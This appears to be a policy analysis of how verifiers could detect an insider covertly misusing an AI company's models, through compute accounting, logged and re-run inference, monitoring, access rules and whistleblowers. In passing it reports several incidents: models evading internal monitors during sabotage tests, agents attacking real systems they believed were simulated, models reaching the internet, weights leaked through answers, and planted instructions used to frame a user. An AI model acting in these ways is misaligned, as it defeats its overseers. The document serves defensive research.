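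OpenAI already tracks some of its computing by model. In August 2026, it moved its Astra model into more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical capabilities in cyber offence. OpenAI reported that the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the next week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that drop. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had held about a quarter of the allocation and that the total fell by only about 2%. The total therefore barely changed, although more than half the work on the restricted models had stopped or moved elsewhere.

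These figures show that a company can keep such accounts, but they describe training and come from OpenAI's own records, so they don't show that a verifier could do the same for inference with its own sensors. The accounts would also need to list a version without safeguards separately from the ordinary version, because meter readings would be the same for both and an executive could otherwise run the first under the second's name. And the accounts work only if the restricted model stays on its own chips. If a copy also runs elsewhere in the company, the campaign's compute could again go unnoticed in the company's total.

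## Recording each model run instead of adding up totals

Even good accounts can leave millions of chip-hours a month unexplained, and a covert campaign may need only a few thousand. A verifier could avoid this problem by recording every model run (one request and its answer) and checking a random sample of the records. A false or missing record would count against the developer no matter how little computing the run used.

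Naci Cankaya argues for such records in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. He expects totals, such as the share of computing used for inference, to reveal too little about covert deployment. His example treaty rules include a ban on covert influence campaigns, and he considers secretly using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. He has rival governments in mind, but the executive's campaign is the same kind of violation.

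### From a question to a verdict

The MIRI design builds on one that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Suppose the executive asks a model which legislators might change their minds about a bill. Together, the two designs would treat his question roughly like this:

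1. The question travels into the data centre over a fibre-optic cable, and the answer travels back. A network tap on the cable reads the traffic in both directions.
2. The tap calculates a hash, a short string of digits, from each group of data packets. Anyone with the same packets can recalculate the hash, but nobody can feasibly find different packets that produce it.
3. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer keeps the text, with a list of what each stretch of traffic was. If the developer later changes the text, it will no longer match the hash.
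4. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The developer has to produce the text behind them and the settings of the original run.
5. Computers in a sealed part of the data centre check the text against the hashes, run the declared model on the same question and compare the result with the stored answer.
6. The verifier receives a very short verdict, or the hashes of any traffic that failed.

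Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter, which can be just two glass fibres fused together, gives the developer a copy of everything the tap sends out, so the developer can confirm that it contains only hashes. In the sealed area, the developer, the verifier and a third party each have a small cluster, and no verdict leaves unless the clusters agree. Fast AI chips that nobody fully trusts can still do the re-running if a much simpler device withholds the stored answer from them, so that they can't produce a false match by copying it.

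### What the designs depend on, and what they cost

Both designs require all communication with the monitored chips to pass through a tap. Cankaya and colleagues leave securing the building to others, and acknowledge that radio signals, power lines and heat could carry data out. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the parts for enclosures, sensors and jamming equipment would cost less than 1% as much as the monitored cluster.

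Those defences would not close every hidden channel. Cankaya thinks holding the channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them, and a channel that slow is useless for moving a large model. But at 17 bits a token, about 100 bits per second would be enough to send text as fast as the executive can read it. A leak that is tolerable when guarding against secret training could therefore still be too large when guarding against secret advice.

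The position of the taps matters too. If they are only at the edge of the data centre, a hundred agents could exchange drafts inside it, and the taps would record only the finished plan they send out. The developer would have to supply the agents' intermediate work to explain the plan only if the verifier happened to select it. The MIRI design allows much smaller monitored units, of a few hundred chips each, which would let the taps record more of the agents' messages.

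Little of this exists yet. The Oxford group tested its gateway in a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. The separate parts are more mature. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 commercial devices to capture and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt exchange. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The MIRI design is a working draft with many open questions, and it aims to keep the total cost below 10% of that of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1%.

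Storage should be affordable. For a cluster of 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with 200 bytes of data sent for every token, the Oxford group calculates:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁸ bytes a year

Hard drives for that much data would cost about €22.5 million, or €225 per chip. Nearly all of the data is formatting around the tokens, so a well-designed system would need far less storage.

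### Why an honest re-run may not match

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The developer can easily solve this by recording the seed, the starting number that the random choices come from, so that the verifier can reuse it.

Rounding is harder to handle because chips keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The order of addition depends partly on how many other requests the chip is processing at the same time. When two possible next tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025)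 cites a test in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

Their own method stops such differences from spreading. The verifier feeds the stored answer back into the model and checks, at each position, which token the model would have chosen next with the recorded seed. More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the correct model from a copy whose weights had been compressed to four bits each. Checking also takes less computing time than answering, because a model typically reads text three to five times as fast as it writes.

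Recording each run could catch a model switch that power meters would miss. A version without safeguards uses nearly the same power as the ordinary version, but it has different weights. If the executive used it under the ordinary model's name, a re-run should reveal the switch, most clearly on requests that the ordinary model would refuse.

The remaining mismatches need careful handling. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that honest re-runs of four open models disagreed on only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, but that 41% to 87% of complete answers contained at least one mismatch. A verifier who treated every mismatch as cheating would accuse everybody. Most honest mismatches occur at near-ties, however, so their detector gives more weight to mismatches where the choice was not close. It starts with evidence of 1 and updates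 it after every answer. In simplified form:

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ × (event − q))

The event is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the detector reacts. If q is 5% and λ is 4, a suspicious answer multiplies the evidence by 4.8 and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. The multiplier averages 1 if 5% of answers are suspicious, so honest traffic doesn't increase the evidence on average. The detector raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 200, and the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs. This limit holds only while the requests and the software resemble those used to set q.

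The researchers built the detector to find stolen data hidden in a model's answers. It raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulated honest streams for each model and detected the cruder kind of tampering after a median of 6 to 14 answers. On two of the four models, it almost never detected a subtler kind within 250 answers.

Better records could remove the mismatches altogether. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that repeated runs on Nvidia chips matched to the last bit if five things stayed the same: the type of chip, the weights, the division of work among chips, the software, and the number of requests processed together. Only the number of requests normally changes while a model is running, and recording it takes one whole number per step. Runs failed to match only for a few models whose software let chips add up partial results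 in whatever order they finished.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so a verifier wouldn't need the same chips. On one part of a small model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. It doesn't yet cover training, other manufacturers' chips, or the mixture-of-experts design that most frontier models use, in which only part of the network handles each token. He estimates that re-running 3,200 requests a day on a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about three server processors before counting the program's overhead, and probably at least thirty with it.

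Cryptographic proofs might eventually make the sealed computers unnecessary, because the developer could prove that a run was genuine without showing anyone the text. Full proofs currently take minutes for a single request. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to milliseconds by having the developer commit to all the intermediate values of a run and then reveal a few at random. This gives a weaker guarantee for each run, which matters less when the verifier checks many runs.

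### How many runs to check

If the verifier checks each run with probability p, a single undeclared run escapes with probability 1 − p, and k undeclared runs all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table assumes that the hypothetical developer uses half its chips for inference and leaves the executive's work out of its declarations. It compares the campaign of one million conversations, each counted as one run, with a month of advice in 4,800 answers of 1,000 tokens, about as much as the executive could read. The calculation also assumes that the verifier selects each run independently, the taps capture everything, and a check always exposes an undeclared run. The last column assumes that a re-run uses as much compute as the original.

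| Share of runs checked | Chance of catching the campaign | Chance of catching the advice | Chip-hours for re-running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.5% | 180 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.995% | 5% | 1,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Almost 100% | 38% | 18,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% | 99% | 180,000 |

Even the option in the last row would occupy only 250 chips, or 0.05% of the developer's total. It would almost certainly catch the advice, which uses about 1/2,000 as much computing as the campaign.

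The MIRI design uses the same formula, but p is the share of records that are false and the exponent is the number of checks. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of finding one, whatever the size of the company. At 10% utilisation, the developer's inference comes to about 324 trillion tokens a month, or 32 billion conversations of 10,000 tokens. The campaign would account for 0.003% of those conversations, so 3,000 checks would have only a 9% chance of finding it. A verifier looking for one insider would therefore need a much larger sample to have a 95% chance.

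More checks also bring more false alarms. Checking one conversation in 100,000 means about 320,000 checks a month. If faulty hardware or software spoiled one honest re-run in 100,000, the verifier would have about three mismatches a month to investigate. Cankaya points out that the verifier can't tell from a mismatch alone whether cheating or a stray chip error caused it, so both sides need to agree beforehand on how to investigate one.

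### Keeping the weights inside the monitored clusters

Taps record only the clusters they surround. They are much more useful if the model's weights never leave those clusters, because the verifier then has a record of everything the model does.

Copying a frontier model's weights in the ordinary way would be conspicuous. The weights can fill a terabyte, and they would pass through the taps like any other file, leaving a long series of hashes for the developer to explain. A greater worry is that someone who controls the servers could leak the weights gradually, hidden in normal answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculate that checking answers against re-runs would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. By then the executive's campaign could be over, and the model might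 be out of date.

That figure depends on how much text the cluster sends out. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same results, which leave room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token, to 200,000 chips running at full capacity. An attacker who controlled every answer could smuggle the model out in under three days. This worst case suggests that the largest companies would need exact re-runs, which leave far less room for hidden data.

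Confinement also has to start early, because installing taps can't recover copies of the weights that have already left. For the same reason, it can't work for open-weight models, whose weights are already public. Companies also have legitimate reasons to move weights, such as to a cloud provider that serves their customers, and each new site would need its own taps.

### Measuring use by account

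If the records include who made each request, the verifier can compare the campaign with one person's normal use. The campaign is only about 1/32,000 of the hypothetical developer's monthly inference, but it is much larger relative to the 700 million tokens the average Meta employee uses each month, or even the roughly 7 billion the median OpenAI researcher uses.

| Workload over a month | Tokens | Compared with average Meta employee | Compared with median OpenAI researcher |
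|---|---|---|---|
| Advice the executive reads himself | 4.8 million | 1/150 | 1/1,500 |
| The same advice with 1,000 tokens of work behind each token | 4.8 billion | 7 times | 0.7 times |
| One million conversations | 10 billion | 14 times | 1.4 times |
| 100 agents, counting only what they write | 13 billion | 19 times | 1.9 times |
| 100 agents that also reread their records | 445 billion | 640 times | 64 times |

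Because the same campaign would stand out in one office and look ordinary in another, the best comparison is with the person's own past use and that of colleagues in similar jobs. If the executive normally uses 20 million tokens a month, the campaign multiplies that by 500, however much the researchers in his office use. Using the model only for advice would not stand out even against his own past use.

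Any threshold will also flag innocent people. Suppose the company has 10,000 accounts, one of them belonging to the executive, and an alarm detects 90% of covert campaigns but also flags 1% of innocent accounts each month. It would raise about 100 false alarms a month, and only about one in 110 alarms would be real. An alarm is therefore far too weak to justify an accusation, but it leaves a reviewer with about 100 accounts to check instead of 10,000.

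Heavy legitimate users would cause many of the false alarms. The median OpenAI researcher's spending roughly quadrupled between July and late August 2026, so a rule that flagged anyone whose use had tripled could have flagged half the research staff. Comparing people with their colleagues in the same week would correct for most of a shared increase like that, but not for the jump when one person starts a large project.

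Shared service accounts can cause both false alarms and missed misuse. A company's software often makes requests for many people through one account, and a busy shared account might handle a trillion tokens a month. A new product could double that use overnight and set off an alarm, while the campaign would add only 1% and go unnoticed. The verifier would need each request to identify the person or program that made it, and each shared account to have a named owner.

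Automated agents make usage totals even harder to interpret, because how much a person can type or read no longer limits use. The three-person team at OpenAI, with its coding agents, used more tokens in a month than any of the campaigns in the table. If each agent had its own account, each account's use might look modest, so the meter should add an agent's tokens to the total of whoever started it. Project totals would also help, since a large campaign could involve several people with unremarkable accounts.

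All of this depends on account names correctly identifying the people using them. A tap can show that a request arrived under a certain name, and a re-run can show that the model gave the recorded answer, but neither can show who sent the request. Senior executives may also be able to have accounts created or exempted from review, so somebody outside their control should run the login system.

Even if the account names are correct, the taps miss nothing and every re-run matches bit for bit, the verifier knows only that the executive's account sent certain questions to a certain model, that the model gave certain answers, and that the company declared the session as internal use. All of this would also be true if he had been planning a product launch. A declared use can still break the rules, and only the text of his questions and what he did with the answers could show whether this one did.

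## Reviewing what models are asked to do

To use the text of the executive's requests as evidence, the company first records each request, along with who made it and what their job is. Software screens the records because there are far too many for people to read. The company then links sessions that belong to the same piece of work and passes the suspicious ones to human reviewers, who need to report to somebody the executive doesn't control. If one step fails, the later steps can't work.

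*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* says that AI companies should at least log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up on worrying patterns. The paper is about the risk that the AI itself might be scheming. The same logs would help to catch an executive who was covertly misusing the models, but analysts would have to look for different patterns.

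### What AI companies monitored in 2026

Anthropic uses AI models to check transcripts of internal use afterward. According to the company's August 2026 description, quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* in the newsletter thezvi, coverage ranges from all the reasoning output of the most common agent software to 0.02% of general traffic. People then read roughly 50 cases a week.

These monitors look mainly for a model that deceives its user, sabotages its task, weakens security or hides from oversight. A model that faithfully helps the executive does none of this. Anthropic's list of risks includes undermining decisions within major governments, but this refers to a model acting on its own. The company also doesn't monitor some non-coding use, though it logs most of that use. At a sampling rate of 0.02%, the chance that any session in a 100-session campaign is screened would be about 2%.

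Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. By 1 January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. Such records would be closer to what a verifier needs, although they could leave out an executive's political planning if it doesn't count as AI development.

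OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that monitors all internal use in which an Astra model operates tools, and alerts people who can stop the work. This system, too, looks for misbehaving models, and it could miss a conversation about political strategy that involves no tools. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI described their internal monitoring for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which concluded that AI agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations despite the safeguards.

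*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists, among the risks of internal models, that people inside AI companies could misuse them without the developer's safeguards in place. Anthropic's August report has no separate category for this kind of misuse. The report's four threat models cover misaligned AI, automated research and two levels of chemical and biological weapons, according to a security blogger's reading of it, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

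### Finding 100 sessions among 10 million

Suppose the hypothetical developer's staff and their agents hold 10 million sessions a month, and 100 of those sessions belong to a covert campaign. An automatic screen catches 90% of the campaign's sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones:

true flags = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false flags = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one flag in a hundred identifies real misuse. Reading one month's flags at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, or a month's work for ten or eleven people. A large company could staff that, but at Anthropic's rate of 50 cases a week, reading them would take almost four years.

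A false-alarm rate of 0.1% may also be hard to achieve. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cites an earlier screen, designed mainly to stop people from extracting information about weapons of mass destruction, that refused 0.38% of production traffic. Newer screens may do better, but an illegitimate political plan is harder to define than a request for help with a nerve agent.

A second screen can remove many of the false flags. Anthropic's cuts them by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true flags. The table shows how a similar screen would perform here if it lost 60% of the true flags.

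| Method | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen that flags 0.38% of innocent sessions | 38,000 | 90 | 0.2% |
| Screen that flags 0.1% of innocent sessions | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| The 0.1% screen followed by a filter | 54 | 36 | 40% |

Losing 54 true flags matters a great deal if the filter always discards the same kind of session, a possibility thezvi raises about Anthropic's filter. Otherwise it may not matter, because reviewers need only one true flag to start an inquiry. Here, all 100 sessions serve one man's plan, so a filter that mistakes the first for routine lobbying could easily make the same mistake with the rest.

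Human reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic found that staff who checked its training environments sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms. A reviewer who has to read 111 legitimate sessions for every one that involves misuse may start to do the same.

The model can also make its own use harder to screen. When OpenAI's testers asked Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. The screen should therefore run on a model that the executive can't instruct, and it shouldn't rely only on the written reasoning of the model under review.

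The whole chain can be written as a product:

chance that one session leads to a report = share logged × share screened × chance of a flag × chance that the filter keeps it × chance that a reviewer passes it on

With illustrative values of 95%, 25%, 90%, 40% and 50%, the chance that any one session leads to a report is 4.3%. If the 100 sessions are independent, the chance that at least one leads to a report is about 99%. But if the executive's account is among the 5% of use that nobody logs, the chance is zero.

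Outsiders can't replace these invented values with real ones. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* says that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish the missing rates and the delay before detection, and warns that the results are informative only if the staged attacks resemble real ones. The company would therefore have to stage a political plot by a person to test whether its monitoring would catch the executive's campaign. A test with a rogue coding agent would provide little evidence of that.

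### Linking sessions over time

Even a careful reader might find nothing wrong in any one session. Forethought also points out that defensive work can look like an attack, since somebody has to find a security flaw before anyone can fix it. A team that protects elections might ask which false claims would mislead voters in a particular district, and the executive might ask the same question so that he can spread those claims. Telling the two apart may require reviewing many sessions, as Forethought recommends.

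Companies have found this useful against other threats. Anthropic caught several attacks made through hijacked customer accounts only by looking across many requests, according to rud.is, and is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an agent's steps can each look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI now monitors the sequence as well. The executive's campaign lasts several months, so a verifier would want the company to keep its internal records for much longer than 30 days.

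Linking sessions by account can almost eliminate the base-rate problem. If the 10 million sessions come from 10,000 accounts, the average account has 1,000 sessions and one false flag a month. The executive's account has about 90 flags. If false flags occur at random, selecting accounts with at least ten flags in a month would wrongly select one about once in 75 years.

In reality, false flags would cluster in certain jobs. The company's lobbyists write to legislators all day, and the screen might flag a tenth of their sessions, or 100 a month each, which is more than it flags for the executive. If fifty people do such work, his account is one of 51 on the list. Reviewers can read that many closely and compare each person's requests with their job. This comparison is more likely to expose a junior engineer who suddenly asks about electoral law than an executive, whose job gives him a reason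 to ask about almost anything.

Linking by account doesn't help if the campaign is spread across many accounts. If fifty people each hold two of the 100 sessions, each account gets about two flags, and none stands out. The company could instead link sessions by project or content, such as the same list of wavering legislators or repeated passages from one draft. Anthropic (2026) already tracks outside groups that abuse its models, giving each a designator. It also plans to automate investigations across many users by January 2027, starting with cyber attacks.

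No method of linking sessions can recover the parts of a plan that the executive works out by telephone or with another company's model. There are also only four sessions to link if he needs only four good answers.

Old logs become more useful when somebody learns what to look for. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that found four cases of models reaching the open internet, about one in 120 million transcripts. Thezvi notes that Anthropic had missed such incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The campaign's sessions would be more than a thousand times as common as those cases, but a plan to win over legislators leaves no technical trace as distinctive as an attack on a website.

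### Refusals and alerts from the model

A model can refuse to help before any reviewer acts. The refusal also gives reviewers a good reason to read the session. OpenAI has trained Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so one suspicious session could make the model stricter in that user's later sessions.

Refusals are less reliable against somebody who keeps trying. OpenAI tests Astra with automated attackers that change their approach over many turns, and passes the model only if it withholds unsafe help in every attempt. A model that refuses 99% of independent attempts has only a 37% chance of refusing 100 in a row. Even screens that companies worked hard to build have weaknesses. Anthropic built an automated attacker to test its screens for biological weapons, and within 24 to 48 hours the attacker matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24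 tests.

An executive with a helpful-only model has no refusals to overcome. Forethought suggests companies could avoid training such models or offer them only through an interface that logs and monitors use. Even if a company did this, its technical staff would still fine-tune models for research, and fine-tuning can produce a model that ignores its original rules.

Forethought also recommends that AI systems alert independent parties when somebody asks for help with a coup. The alert could reach outsiders even if the executive controlled every human reviewer. But the model would have to recognise the plot, and models can misjudge their situation. In the security tests that Anthropic is investigating, testers told its models that their surroundings were simulated. The models then attacked real systems, and may have explained away evidence that they were real. A model could similarly dismiss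 a real plot as a test, or mistake a novelist's research for a plot.

If every flag from the 0.1% screen went straight to outsiders, they would receive about 10,000 false reports a month. Each would expose an employee's work to strangers, and some would accuse an innocent person of a serious crime. Even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce ten false reports a month.

People could also abuse automatic reporting. Someone might hide instructions in a document so that a colleague's model reports the colleague. OpenAI says that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks through outside content in the company's tests, compared with 96.23% for an earlier model. If 0.21% of attempts to frame someone also succeeded, one success would take about 480 attempts on average. A government that received the alerts could use them to monitor its political opponents. A model that was secretly loyal to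 someone would also be the least likely to report that person.

These are good reasons not to let a model report people directly to the police. An alert sent only to several independent reviewers, so that they can read the session, would do less harm if it were wrong, and the executive couldn't easily withdraw it once it was sent. He might still be able to have the alert function removed from the version he uses, so the company's own logs can't depend on that function.

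### Studying use without reading conversations

Complete logs contain trade secrets, legal advice and private messages, so a company has good reason to limit who can read them. *Clio* (2024) presents a system that summarizes raw conversations into broad patterns of use, much as Google Trends does for web searches. Such reports could show a board or a regulator what a company's models are used for without exposing individual conversations.

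These reviews could also reveal a large persuasion campaign. If a campaign of one million conversations ran as internal use, it would add a tenth to the developer's 10 million monthly sessions and would probably appear as a new, very noticeable group.

The 100 planning sessions would be much harder to see. If 50,000 sessions a month involve writing to officials and legislators, chance alone would typically change that number by more than 200. Sorting sessions into smaller groups would make the campaign stand out more, but a group that contains little except one man's plan would also identify him. A system that protects privacy should leave that group out of the report, just as it should leave out an innocent employee's medical questions, so the report would not show the campaign.

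One compromise is to have software screen every session but show reviewers only the flagged ones, with a code in place of each name. If the code stays the same from month to month, reviewers can link a person's sessions without knowing who that person is. This would protect one researcher among thousands, but it would do little to disguise the executive, because reviewers need to know his role to interpret his requests, and he may be the only person who has it.

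### When the suspect controls the records

An executive might be able to avoid logging altogether. Forethought expects that chief executives could demand unmonitored access, perhaps by arguing that it would make them more productive or reduce the company's legal liability. Employees would find it hard to stop them.

An accident at Anthropic shows that records can be missing even when nobody is hiding anything. According to rud.is, an employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, which also ran unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. It believes the agent made an honest mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Using a model for political advice would leave no such damage to notice.

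The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the screens for biological weapons on traffic from about 50,000 contractors, along with the record of what the screens would have flagged. Anthropic later screened the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. A verifier should therefore insist that no single setting can disable both the screen and the underlying log.

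A company can make a log tamper-evident with hashes like those from the network taps. Each new hash is calculated from the latest entry and the previous hash:

new hash = H(new entry, previous hash)

If somebody changes or deletes an old entry, its hash and all the later ones no longer match. An executive who controlled the log could have the whole chain recalculated, so the company would also need to send the latest hash to several outsiders, perhaps every hour. At 32 bytes each, the hashes would total less than a kilobyte a day and reveal nothing about the text. Forethought recommends a similar precaution for model weights, keeping copies of their digital fingerprint in several safe places.

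This protects only sessions that enter the log. To detect missing ones, the verifier needs a separate count of what the models produced. Anthropic has built some of the technology for this. According to its roadmap, it now signs all its internal token traffic and has a prototype for checking that outputs came from a particular set of weights. If a trusted device counted every token, the verifier could compare the total with the log. Even the 4.8 million tokens of a month's advice would then show up as missing. The device would have to be outside his control, because otherwise he could order his staff to certify a false count.

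An outside custodian could also keep an encrypted copy of the whole log, with somebody else holding the key. At 17 bits per token, the 60 trillion tokens that Meta's employees used in one month would fill about 130 terabytes. Hard drives with that capacity would cost roughly €2,300 at the prices in the Oxford group's estimate. Securing the archive would be harder than storing it, because it would hold a company's most valuable secrets and attract thieves and foreign governments.

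The reviewers need the same independence as the records. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. That makes sense if the model is misbehaving, but not if the user is the suspect. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review of the company's risk report, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support their funding, access and independence. Such evaluators could investigate an executive only if they chose which of his sessions to read and he had no say over their pay or dismissal.

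He could still order the company to stop logging, but the hourly hashes would stop too, and the outsiders would know within an hour that something had changed. A missing hash would prove nothing by itself, because servers also fail for innocent reasons. The outsiders would need the right to demand an explanation, and a court or regulator willing to act if the executive refused. Forethought argues that safeguards a leader can remove are still worthwhile, partly because many people might seize power only if an easy opportunity arose.

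## Access rules, staff reports and traces outside the company

Reviewers who start from a log may have to find 100 sessions among 10 million. A company can avoid that search by controlling who may use a model. If the executive isn't permitted to use a model without safeguards, he breaks a rule as soon as he opens one, and the verifier can detect this using only the login record and the list of permitted users. Staff who know about the campaign and outsiders who notice its effects can also expose it, however little computing it uses.

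### Limiting who can use a model

Forethought recommends security that prevents unauthorised access to models that lack safeguards, even by senior executives. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that a company could tell a regulator its criteria for granting access, roughly how many employees and contractors have each type of access, and how many can use helpful-only versions. The types of access include running a model, fine-tuning it and handling its weights, and they cover retired models that are still highly capable. Fine-tuning is included because it can remove a model's safeguards.

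A company that reports "about 40" users of a helpful-only model every quarter could add the executive without changing the figure. The verifier therefore needs the exact list, with names or permanent codes, and login records from a system that he doesn't control. It can then look for logins by people who aren't on the list, and for people on the list whose jobs don't require access. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, also ask for the seniority of the people with access, which would help because a chief executive would stand out on a list of safety testers.

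Access rules have to cover settings as well as models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that some internal users can change a model's behavioural guidelines, its standing instructions and the tools it can access. An executive who can change these settings might get much of what he wants from the ordinary version of the model.

Access rules fail if the person misusing the model already has permission for legitimate reasons, or if he uses a public model. They also fail if an employee with permission enters his questions for him, although at least one other person has then seen the questions.

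### Approval by several people

The company could require several people to agree before anyone opens a model without safeguards. The IAPS guide lists this kind of authorisation among the measures that a company should report. Suppose the login system picks two approvers at random from a group of ten, and three of the ten are loyal to the executive. The chance that both approvers are loyal to him is:

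3/10 × 2/9 = 1/15 ≈ 7%

So there is a 93% chance that at least one independent approver sees his first request. With three approvers, the chance that all of them are loyal to him falls to 1 in 120. But if only two are required and he can keep asking, he has about an even chance of getting two loyal approvers within ten attempts. The company therefore has to record refused requests and send them to somebody outside his control. If he chooses the approvers himself, or they all depend on him for promotion, a second signature adds very little protection.

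An independent approver can still make the wrong decision. The executive might say that he wants to test how the model handles election disinformation, which is a real research topic, and the approver can't know what he will ask once he has access. But the approval process records a dated reason that a reviewer can later compare with the log. If permission expires after a week, the executive has to give a reason again. If 200 researchers renewed every week and two approvers each spent five minutes on every request, approvals would take about 33 hours a week. A large company could easily staff that, though researchers would probably complain about the delays.

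Companies don't claim to be secure against every insider. The IAPS guide quotes Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which said that "sophisticated insiders" remained out of scope for the security standard the company was then applying.

### How many people have to keep the secret

Secret projects are harder to hide when many people work on them. Baker and colleagues counted the people whom companies credited for large models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The lists probably leave out others who might notice a violation, such as data centre staff. If n people other than the executive know about a violation, and each independently reports it with probability q, then:

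chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| People who know | Chance of a report if q = 1% | Chance of a report if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 287 (everyone credited for GPT-4) | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 85 (its core contributors) | 57% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |
| 2 | 2% | 19% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

These figures are probably too high, especially for small groups. The executive would choose people he trusts, and many contributors to a large project never learn its full purpose. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and they doubt it would be robust for small deployments of a frontier model, which need few people. The figures may also fall for large projects because, as Forethought warns, AI systems that take over employees' work remove potential whistleblowers.

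Baker and colleagues describe a programme that would make reporting easier. The company would regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier has secured. All visits would last the same time, so the company couldn't tell who had reported something. Each employee could read the company's declarations about their own work on a supervised computer, with the screen hidden from both sides' representatives, and tell the verifier if anything was wrong. The programme could also pay for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting fines and awarded about $600 million in 2023. Since rewards can encourage false accusations, Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for reports that the verifier can confirm independently.

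Interviews could help even if nobody wants to report anything. Employees hiding a violation have to lie consistently, and employees who don't know about it may contradict a false declaration. For example, an administrator who has never heard of the executive's campaign might notice that the access list is missing an account she set up for him. The verifier and the company would have to agree on a narrow set of questions to protect trade secrets. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

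All of this requires the company's cooperation, and the executive may be able to influence which employees attend. The verifier could compare the company's list of relevant staff with publications and social media profiles, but this would not identify a personal assistant who passes on the executive's questions.

### People who carry out the plan

One reply to Baker and colleagues' doubt is that the campaign also needs people to buy the advertisements, run the accounts, pay the bills and meet the legislators. Baker and colleagues list finance, procurement and legal staff among the people who might know about a hidden data centre, and similar staff could notice unusual political spending. If q is 1%, the chance of a report rises from 2% when two people carry out the plan to 18% when 20 do.

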